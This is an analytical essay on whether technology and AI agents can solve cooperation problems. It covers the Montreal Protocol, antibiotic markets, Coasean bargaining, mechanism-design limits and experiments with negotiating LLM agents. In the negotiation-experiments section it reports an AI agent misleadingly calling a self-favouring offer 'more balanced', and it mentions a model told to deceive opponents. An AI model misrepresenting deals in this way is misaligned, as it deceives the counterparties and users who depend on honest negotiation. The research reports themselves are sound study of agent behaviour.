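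Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that none of the treaty's 197 parties had withdrawn by July 2026.

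Many people think phasing out CFCs was easy because industry already had substitutes. If so, the substitutes did more than the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, even though the treaty usually gets the credit. This view is partly right. Pump-action sprays were a cheap replacement for CFC aerosols, and the United States banned most of those aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

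The United States also had unusually strong reasons to act. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that following the Protocol's rules would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoiding skin cancer, would be $1,373 billion if it acted alone and $3,575 billion if the other parties acted too. On those figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because acting alone would repay the cost 65 times over. Sunstein grants that the numbers are open to question, but thinks the perception of a bargain explains American enthusiasm for the Protocol.

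If the United States had acted alone, though, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The agency expected the world to lose half its ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the treaty. But European governments wanted only a freeze on CFCs, partly to protect their manufacturers, and developing countries did not think the cuts were worth the cost to them.

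The substitutes were also less ready than in the popular story. Air conditioners and refrigerators needed new chemicals, and chemists had known of promising candidates for decades. Manufacturers started work on them in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that any government would make customers switch. The economist Eugenie Dugoua describes this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), where she tests whether the treaty restarted the research.

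Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, to allow for a general rise in research. Before the treaty there were about five patents a year for each substitute. Afterwards there were about 21 more a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400%. A second method, which treated all 14 substitutes as one group, gave an increase of 135%. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, though both estimates are large.

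Patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, with a clear effect only from 1989. If firms had already made the discoveries and kept them secret until they were worth patenting, patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty was signed, because rivals would have raced to file. Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes that consumers never encounter, such as those in industrial cleaning, which makes it less likely that the research was driven mainly by public alarm about the ozone hole over Antarctica.

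The Montreal Protocol gave firms a reason to expect buyers for CFC substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that international regulation offered DuPont, the largest CFC producer, a chance at more profitable markets when its CFC business was becoming less profitable. Research then made further cuts cheaper. In 1987 governments had agreed only to halve CFCs by 1998, but in 1990 and 1992 they moved to a complete ban and added more chemicals to the list. Dugoua thinks the modest but binding treaty made the ambitious one possible by lowering the cost of further cuts.

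Two other parts of the treaty dealt with countries that might have preferred to stay out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban products made with these chemicals, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supplies and its customers. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that the economist Scott Barrett has contrasted this with the Paris climate agreement. Developing countries also got more time and money. A fund set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million if more of them joined. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021) reports that the fund went on to provide $3.73 billion to 148 countries.

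*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that without the Montreal Protocol, CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is a long projection from 13 years of data on about 30 countries. But the history of research on CFC substitutes also suggests that government action mattered. Firms halted this research around 1981, although the chemistry was promising, and did not finish it until governments gave them a reason to.

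### Antibiotics

AI is already helping scientists look for new antibiotics. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design molecules against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA, a dangerous bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. These molecules were still being tested in September 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026). Other researchers trained an AI to pick the most promising gonorrhoea drug from 6 million molecules. The chosen molecule cured an infection in a laboratory model of the vagina, as Nahas (2026) reported in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*. Gavi's *How generative AI and physics can help design new antibiotics* (July 2026) describes the use of AI and physics simulations to design peptides, short chains of amino acids, meant to kill resistant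 bacteria.

Finding a drug is only part of the problem, because doctors try not to use the newest antibiotics. Every use gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance, so hospitals save new drugs for infections that nothing else can cure. This is sensible medicine, but it leaves the manufacturer with very few sales. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018, after about 15 years and a billion dollars of work, and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

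One remedy is to pay for access to an antibiotic by the year, regardless of how much is used. Since 2022 the National Health Service in England has paid up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics on these terms. A wider British scheme, launched in 2024, offers up to £20 million a year per drug. The PASTEUR Act, a bill to set up similar subscriptions in the United States, lapsed in three successive Congresses between 2020 and early 2025.

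Subscriptions remove the conflict between selling a drug and keeping it in reserve, but they give countries another chance to free ride. Even £20 million a year for ten years comes to £200 million, a fraction of what Achaogen spent. Several rich countries would have to subscribe before a firm could count on recovering its costs, and each benefits if the others pay enough to bring the drug to market without its help. Research grants help earlier in the process. CARB-X (2026), which funds the early development of antibiotics, announced $1.4 million on 3 December for a possible treatment for drug-resistant diarrhoeal infections. Such grants reduce what a firm spends on development, but they don't provide a buyer for the drug.

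An antibiotic's effectiveness is a common-pool resource. A patient who takes one for a mild infection gets some benefit, while everyone shares the loss as resistance grows. Each new drug therefore gives doctors and governments another resource to protect. The best optimistic reply is that AI might one day supply new antibiotics faster than bacteria adapt to them. Doctors would then have less need to ration them, and firms could sell them like other medicines. That would require much cheaper clinical trials as well as faster discovery.

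### Who gains from using the discovery

These cases suggest asking whether the people who would have to change their behaviour would themselves gain from the new technology. Pittsburgh households that switched to gas got a convenient fuel, and their neighbours got cleaner air. A hospital that buys a new antibiotic and holds it in reserve mostly protects other people's future patients, so somebody has to arrange for those who benefit to share the cost.

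Even a technology that eventually becomes the cheapest option may need government help first. Solar panels are now very cheap, and the essay predicts that they will make the cleanest energy the cheapest too. A reader pointed out that reaching this price took decades of government research and subsidies. AI could shorten that stage by doing more of the research, but factories and power lines would still have to be built. Barrett and Dannenberg found that knowledge can also change the payoffs without an invention, by locating a danger point precisely.

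Some discoveries make cooperation harder. The essay counts whaling among technology's successes, because kerosene and other petroleum products replaced whale oil. But whalers with faster ships and explosive harpoons killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, long after kerosene had become the standard lamp fuel. Most countries stopped commercial whaling only in the 1980s, under an international moratorium. AI that speeds up invention in general will speed up the development of technologies that make overhunting easier, as well as substitutes like kerosene.

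A solution to one problem can cause another. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, as the World Trade Organization notes. The Montreal Protocol now requires countries to phase down HFCs as well. Countries were able to add this requirement by amending the existing treaty instead of negotiating a new one.

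## The view that AI agents will make bargaining cheap enough

When a cleaner technology costs its user more than it saves them, others who would benefit can offer to pay for it. The economist Ronald Coase explored this idea in 1960. Suppose a factory's smoke does $60 of harm to a neighbour, and a filter that stops the smoke costs $40. If the neighbour has a legal right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter, because it would otherwise have to pay the neighbour at least $60 to put up with the smoke. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the neighbour can offer it $50 to fit the filter, which leaves each of them $10 better off.

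The law determines who pays for the filter, but the factory installs it whether or not it has the right to smoke. If the filter cost 80, it would not be installed in either case. The neighbour would offer no more than 60 for it, and a factory without the right to smoke would rather pay the neighbour 70 to accept the smoke than buy the filter.

Economists call this the Coase theorem, although they disagree about what it assumes and what it claims (Medema, 2020). McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, divide it into two claims about what happens when property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. The first is that the parties will settle on the efficient amount of pollution, and the second is that this amount will be the same whoever held the rights at the start.

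Bargaining usually has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Suppose the factory has the right to smoke and the harm of 60 falls on 60 households, each of which loses 1. The filter is still worth 20 more than it costs. But if reaching and settling with each household costs 0.5, the bargaining costs 30 and the deal is no longer worth making. If AI agents could do the same work for 0.01 per household, the bargaining would cost 0.6.

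### An agent for everyone

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could lower bargaining costs in this way across much of daily life. He expects people to have personal agents that have information about their tastes and circumstances and can deal with millions of other agents. This information might include, for example, that a user will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

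In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel lorries to enter the street. A delivery firm's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and chooses the cheaper one. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the charge. Krier also used to live in a part of London that kept cars out at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local traders. With agents, a taxi could pay to drive through at those times.

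A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would need every homeowner to accept a price, so any one of them could demand an absurd sum. Krier has several ideas for dealing with holdouts, people who refuse a worthwhile deal to get a larger share of it. One is a bargaining club in which residents would pool their claims. Each member would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because all members would receive the same price, exaggerating would not raise anyone's payment and might make the deal fail.

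People who keep naming huge prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the value they declare. A resident who blocks a project by claiming that a house is worth $10 million would owe tax on $10 million. A group that vetoes a project would also have to compensate the people who lose out, such as those who would have paid lower rents.

Krier still relies on the state. If the delivery firm agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to enforce the contract. Governments would also define property rights and forbid some things, such as making a dangerous pathogen, no matter how much someone offers to pay. Money would not settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood. On these, Krier would let agents take part in votes where rich and poor count equally.

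### The economists' case and a British programme

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious version of the argument. They note that AI agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. People also settle early because their time is scarce. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and hold many such negotiations at once.

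Agents might also make better kinds of market practical. Since 1962 economists have known of a procedure that matches two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Participants on each side must rank a long list of options, which is tedious. An agent could draw up the ranking from a description in ordinary language or from behaviour, such as a house buyer repeatedly choosing homes near parks. If agents routinely asked awkward questions, a job applicant could also find out about maternity leave without revealing anything.

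Shahidi and colleagues do not predict that markets will work better overall. Sellers may respond to AI agents by making prices more confusing, and job seekers may flood employers with applications when applying takes little effort. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet made search easy, though many economists had expected them to disappear.

ARIA, a research agency funded by the British government, has committed nearly £50 million to a programme intended to help AI agents coordinate securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) borrows Krier's lorry example and observes that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. The programme pays for open-source tools and basic research. It also includes an Arena, a small economy where ARIA plans to have AI agents run organisations, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA expects to open the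 Arena in early 2027, so the hardest practical test of the idea has not started.

### When each side hides what a deal is worth

Two people might miss a worthwhile deal even if talking took no time or effort, because each can gain by hiding what the deal is worth to them. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. They proved that no way of bargaining can make the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, if the ranges of possible values overlap, taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money.

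The proof covers every possible set of rules. Under any rules, each trader will use the strategy that serves them best. A machine could ask both traders for their true values and then play those strategies for them. Neither trader would have any reason to lie to it, because it would already do what they would have done themselves. So it is enough to prove that no machine of this kind can bring about every worthwhile trade. A faithful AI agent is very like that machine. It bargains according to what its user would really accept, and it bluffs when bluffing helps the user.

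The traders would be honest if the buyer paid the seller's value and the seller received the buyer's. For example, if the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller gets 0.8. Neither can improve their own price by lying, but somebody has to supply the 0.3 difference.

Suppose the seller's and buyer's values for an object can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every number equally likely. In one simple procedure, each trader names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of the seller's value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of the buyer's value plus 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

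With these strategies, the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average. The loss is easy to work out. For a positive gap *d* between the two values, the probability density is 1 − *d*, so the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. The traders miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the smallest gains.

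A supporter of Krier could fairly say that 84% is a good result if the alternative is no bargaining at all. A fixed price can also get round the theorem if both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. For example, a price of 50 suits everyone if they agree that the filter costs less than 45 and the smoke does at least 55 of harm. Air sensors and AI analysis of medical records might establish facts like these.

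Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, also report that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, doubling both numbers cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. AI agents could bring more traders together, but neighbours who want a factory to stop emitting smoke can bargain only with that factory.

Making negotiation easier may even cause a new difficulty. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the best procedure works only if the traders can walk away from gains they know about. In the example, the prices of 0.52 and 0.48 reveal that a deal at 0.5 would suit both. Tired people may really give up at that point, but it is hard to believe that AI agents, which don't tire, would do the same. If the traders expect to reopen talks, they have more reason to bluff in the first round.

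### When everyone has to agree

Private information does more damage in large groups. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where only each person knows how much they would gain or lose. As the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero. In one example, this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

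Suppose a developer would gain 60 from a new building for every resident nearby. Each resident would lose between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The developer can't tell who would lose most, so offers each resident the full 60.

| Number of residents | Chance that the building is worth more than it costs the residents | Chance that all of them accept 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
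| 2 | 68% | 36% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% |

Because the average loss is only 50, having more residents makes it more certain that the building is worthwhile overall, but also more likely that at least one resident would lose more than 60.

The developer could offer more to residents who say they would lose more, but then everyone has a reason to exaggerate. In a large group, one person's answer hardly affects whether the project goes ahead, so exaggerating carries almost no risk. To win over a resident who really would lose 100, the developer has to pay nearly 100 to everyone.

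Krier's bargaining club does not fully avoid this problem. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same price, that price has to be at least as high as the highest minimum among the residents. The resident with that minimum can raise the price by exaggerating it. The club should work better when the developer has many possible sites and doesn't need any particular resident to agree.

A tax on declared values can discourage bluffing if the rate matches the yearly chance of a sale. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a developer will pay the price a resident has declared. Adding $1,000 to an honest price then brings in an extra $50 a year on average, and a 5% tax cancels that gain. Residents would still gain by exaggerating under a 1% tax, and by declaring too little under a 20% tax, so someone has to estimate the chance of a sale. Even at the right rate, a resident who could not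 bear to move pays as much tax as one who declares the same price as a bluff.

Krier describes the new institutions as ones people could join voluntarily, but a holdout would be unlikely to join one that taxes holding out. The tax, the loss of voting weight and the duty to compensate all weaken a resident's right to refuse. It may be sensible to weaken that right to get things built, but a public authority would have to impose the change. City governments already do something similar when they approve a building over the neighbours' objections.

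### When people can stay out

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone takes part in the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a voluntary agreement must also leave people free not to take part. They split bargaining into two stages. People first decide whether to join, and then those who joined make the best deal they can.

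Suppose ten residents would each get a benefit of 3 from a shared garden that costs 12. The garden is worth 30 in total, so they would gain 18 by building it. If five join and split the cost, each pays 2.40 and gains 0.60, while the five who stay out gain 3 each. A resident who expects five others to pay would gain 1 by joining and paying 2, but 3 by staying out. A resident is therefore better off joining only if the garden wouldn't get built without them.

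Five people would be enough, but nobody wants to be one of the five. Suppose the residents decide independently, all with the same chance of joining, and that four members would not build the garden because they would only break even. Apart from the case where nobody joins, the only equilibrium of this kind is one where each resident joins about 20% of the time and the garden gets built less than 4% of the time.

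Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs were enough to upset the efficient equilibrium. This is a problem for the view that AI will solve the problem by making bargaining cheap, because cheap bargaining still has some cost. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen used a different model of contract negotiations and found that outcomes were always efficient with only two players. With three or more players and voluntary participation, every equilibrium they consider reasonable is inefficient in some situations.

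Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment with real people. The players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups.

An all-or-nothing contract seems to offer a solution. Suppose the garden goes ahead only if all ten residents sign, and each then pays 1.20 and gains 1.80. If anyone refuses, there is no garden, so nobody can enjoy it without paying. Signing is also safe, because nobody owes anything unless the other nine sign. AI agents could draft such a contract and collect the signatures in seconds.

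However, the contract has two weaknesses. If one resident refuses, the other nine still value the garden at a total of 27 and could build it for 12. A resident who expects them to build it will refuse, and gain 3 instead of 1.80. The contract works only if the others really would abandon the garden, which would mean giving up a total gain of 15.

If they can somehow bind themselves to abandon it, every resident gains a veto. One could refuse to sign without a payment of 10, and the other nine would still be better off paying. If two residents try this, they ask for 20 in total, but the other eight have only 12 to gain. A resident who dislikes gardens also has a veto, and the others can't easily tell that resident from one who is bluffing.

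Asking for fewer signatures makes holdouts less of a threat, but it brings back free riding.

| Signatures needed | Each signer's gain if exactly that many sign | Gain to a resident who stays out | Refusals the plan can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | nothing, as the garden is not built | 0 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 5 |

Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly when a factory proposes to increase its emissions. If the factory has to buy their permission and pays only coalition members, every resident has a reason to join. If the residents have to pay the factory to keep its emissions down, they all breathe the cleaner air whether or not they contributed, and the coalition is in the same position as the ten gardeners.

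### Who starts with the right, and who has money

Who holds the legal right at the start therefore affects which bargaining problem is likely. If every resident has a right to clean air, a factory that wants to pollute needs all of them to agree and may face holdouts. The residents have to raise money together to pay the factory not to pollute if it has the right to do so, and some of them may free ride.

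When people have private information, starting rights affect the outcome even with two parties, so the second of Coase's claims fails along with the first. McKelvey and Page studied a polluter and a victim who each know something the other does not, and who bargain over how much pollution to allow. In their model, pollution is always below the efficient level if the victim held the right at the start, and above it if the polluter did. In an earlier experiment, they found that both the inefficiency and the bias towards the original holder of the right were substantial. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, also study how starting rights affect what bargaining can achieve.

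Krier accepts that starting rights matter and calls them a constitutional choice. They matter because people tend to demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and because people differ in wealth. A poor farmer, for example, might sell a factory the right to pollute just because the farm needs cash. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic governments change them. Krier also suggests giving everyone a basic AI agent, perhaps with vouchers like those that pay for schools in Sweden.

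A voucher would give a poor family a good negotiator, but not more money to negotiate with. Suppose a rich family and a poor family live on different streets, each has a child with asthma, and lorry smoke is equally bad for both children. A delivery firm saves 50 a month by driving down either street. If the firm has the right to drive there, the rich family can pay it 60 to stay away and the poor one can't. If the families have the right to refuse, the rich one may ask for 200, while the poor one may accept 40 because the rent is due. Under either rule, the lorries end up on the poor family's street.

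Krier complains that a polluter today is more likely to build a factory in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy area near New York. Cheap bargaining would at least ensure that the favela's residents were compensated, but it would not do much to move the factory. Giving everyone an equal vote on such matters would help more, but somebody would have to decide which matters to settle by voting and which by bargaining. Krier also concedes that people with political power can break their contracts, since nobody has the power to enforce the terms against them.

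### How AI agents bargain in practice

AI agents can already make small trades that people might not bother with. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025. About 70 employees told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then let the agents trade on their own. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or roughly $22 each, and the employees later exchanged the goods. These were two-party sales of personal belongings that affected nobody else, so neither free riders nor holdouts could cause problems.

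Larger experiments test agents that have private information. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether customers were likely to want about 80 units or 40. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gains.

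Better models bargained better, with the strongest tier capturing 98.9% of the gains and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The agents took about three rounds on average, although ideal bargainers would need little more than one. Applying a substantial penalty for each extra round reduced the agents' share of the gains to about 66%, though a round between AI agents takes only seconds.

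These results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite. Both sides knew that each unit cost 30 to make and sold for 60, so some deal was certain to be worthwhile, and the agents only had to agree on its size and price.

How the agents divided the gains depended on which model they used and what instructions they received, which have little to do with the merits of either side. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The instructions mattered more. Liang and Xu told the agents how patient each side was, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. People with equally capable agents might therefore still get unequal deals.

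Erdogan and colleagues tested whether secrets are the main obstacle to bargaining, so that agents would do better if they shared everything. They had ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, play the same games several times, and varied how much each agent knew about the others. In one game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price and could not revise it. The table compares agents that knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked with agents that knew exactly what the goods were worth to everyone.

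| Model | Share of possible gains when agents knew the rankings | Share when they knew the exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents had little trouble identifying who should trade with whom. They failed because they asked for too much. A seller who knows the buyer would pay up to 90 may ask for 85, while the buyer, who knows the seller would accept 30, offers 35. Both would gain by trading at 60, but neither proposes it. In this game, every model asked for a higher price as a seller once it knew the exact values.

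Results were more mixed when agents could talk. In another game, pairs of agents swapped two kinds of goods and could send up to eight messages. Knowing the other side's exact values rather than just its preferences lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. When agents swapped ten kinds of goods and good trades were harder to spot, nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

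In a third game, a buyer and a seller haggled over one object. With six messages, exact values raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but the agreements became lopsided. A Grok seller that made the opening offer took 98.7% of the gains on average. Longer conversations led several other models to much fairer splits, which is some evidence that non-binding talk helps. The agents were not always honest. GPT-5.1 once called an offer "more balanced" when the offer raised GPT-5.1's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal.

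In all these experiments, the researchers made the agents' task easier by telling them exactly what each outcome was worth to their side. Krier's agents would have to work that out themselves, for a user who may not know how much a quiet street is worth. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be easiest when people want something simple. Most house sellers want a good price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things.

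### Small deals and large ones

Making negotiation easier will make the most difference where the stakes are small compared with the effort of negotiating, such as over two pence worth of pollution or a second-hand lamp. If only two people are involved and both can see that a deal is worthwhile, removing almost all of that effort may be enough for them to reach one.

Cheaper bargaining does less for the 60 households near the factory. Their agents can negotiate a deal for 0.6 instead of 30, so a deal that once cost too much to negotiate is now worthwhile for the group. But if the factory has the right to emit smoke, each household would still rather let the other 59 pay for the filter.

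In the largest cooperation failures, negotiating already costs very little compared with what is at stake. Governments, for example, spend very little on climate diplomacy compared with the damage that warming could do. In the earlier example of ten countries, cutting emissions costs a country 5 and brings every country a benefit of 2. If the other nine cut, the tenth gains 15 by joining them and 18 by staying out. Making negotiation free would not change either number. The tenth country would have a reason to cut if the other nine could make their cuts conditional on its cut and convince it that they would hold to that condition.

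## The view that AI can mediate and enforce agreements

The ten countries need to make one another believable, conditional promises ("we will cut if you do"). People often use a third party for this. For example, a buyer who distrusts a seller can leave the money with a lawyer until the goods arrive. But no court can force every government to keep a treaty, and many small deals aren't worth a lawyer's time. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that Dafoe and colleagues proposed in 2020, hope that AI can be the trusted third party in such cases.

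### Four capabilities and their risks

Dafoe and colleagues organise the field around four capabilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions), and they warn that all of them can do harm.

Understanding means predicting what others want and will do. A self-driving car's software, for example, has to estimate whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. But a negotiator who knows what the other side fears can use that knowledge to bully them. Thinking harder doesn't always help cooperation either. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more to a public good when they had to decide quickly.

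Communication ranges from translation to drafting a statement that opposing groups can accept. When interests conflict, a negotiator has to send believable messages and notice when others are lying, which are skills a good liar also needs.

In one example, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would happily let them pass if the drivers behind could promise not to take the space, but they have no way to make that promise believable, so everyone waits. Better ways to make commitments would help here, but they would also make threats more believable.

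Institutions are the rules and norms that shape what people do, from driving customs to constitutions. AI might help set a congestion charge that leaves drivers better off, but a ruler who wants obedience could use the same knowledge of how rules affect behaviour.

The players in a social dilemma may already understand one another perfectly, so the hope is mainly that AI can help with commitment and institutions. Game theorists have worked out several ways to provide them.

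### A mediator that acts for both players

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods. One of its games is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is therefore the dominant strategy.

If the game also has a mediator, in the game-theory sense, either player can delegate to it, and it will play for them. Both players know it will cooperate if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. The table gives one player's result.

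| The player's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects | The other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too. A selfish player can therefore delegate without trusting the other player, as long as the mediator sticks to its plan.

Both players defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player who is certain that the other will defect gets 1 whether they delegate or defect. Even a small chance that the other will delegate makes delegating the better choice. If the mediator charges a fee of 0.1, though, delegating is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%.

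Mediating cooperation is harder in larger groups. In the four-player public goods game, a mediator could contribute everyone's tokens if all four players delegate to it, and contribute none otherwise. This avoids one weakness of the shared garden contract, because the mediator really would abandon the project if anyone stayed out. But one stubborn or confused player can still ruin the plan for everyone.

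A more forgiving mediator could contribute the delegates' tokens whenever at least three players delegate. If only three delegated, they would end with 24 each, and a player who stayed out would get 44. That player would get only 32 by joining them, so free riding would again be the better choice.

### Payments that depend on what people do

A contract can change the payoffs while leaving the players free to choose. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign an agreement that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that person 1.5. If only one player defects, the defector now gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the cooperator also gets 1.5. Cooperating is now the dominant strategy, because it is better whether the other player cooperates (2 against 1.5) or defects (1.5 against 1). Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

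The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that payments each player promises separately do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also note that some things are hard to pay for, such as an object with sentimental value.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two players might not need a third party. Each submits a computer program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets 1 at most, so neither gains by switching.

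This program will defect against a program that behaves identically but has slightly different code, as Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum length is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since provided foundations for the theory that a computer can check.

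Proofs about ordinary programs are much harder to find. Glass describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which the top three ignored the code and played randomly. AI models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. They also had a model write its own programs for repeated games. When told to deceive its opponents, the model did not do much better than them.

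Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player had a sum of money and could either share it equally or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the strategy of the player with the money implied. The winning strategy was to share with anyone who would share in return. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last.

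Cooperating required little sacrifice in this game, however. Glass assumed that extra money matters less to people who already have some, so with 60 at stake, sharing helped the recipient about five times as much as it hurt the giver. Using an AI judge also removes the need for exact copies or proofs, but adds the risk that the judge will misread a strategy.

In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs could cooperate without seeing everything about each other, though they cooperated more when they could learn more. But the players must know that the program they read is the one that will run, because a company could publish a cooperative program and then use a different one.

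### Showing secrets to an AI that forgets them

Specialised hardware offers a partial answer. Some chips have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and they can issue a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that an AI agent in such hardware could deliberately forget a secret and prove that it had, which people can't do.

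This would help with a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a cheaper way to make batteries. A manufacturer won't pay without seeing the method, but has no need to pay after seeing it. A patent would publish the method, and a confidentiality agreement is expensive to police. With secure hardware, the manufacturer's AI agent could study the method, report what it is worth and delete everything if there is no sale.

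Governments could use a similar arrangement to find out whether their terms for an arms treaty overlap. If the terms don't overlap, neither side learns what the other would have conceded. At present, fear of revealing this can discourage governments from talking at all.

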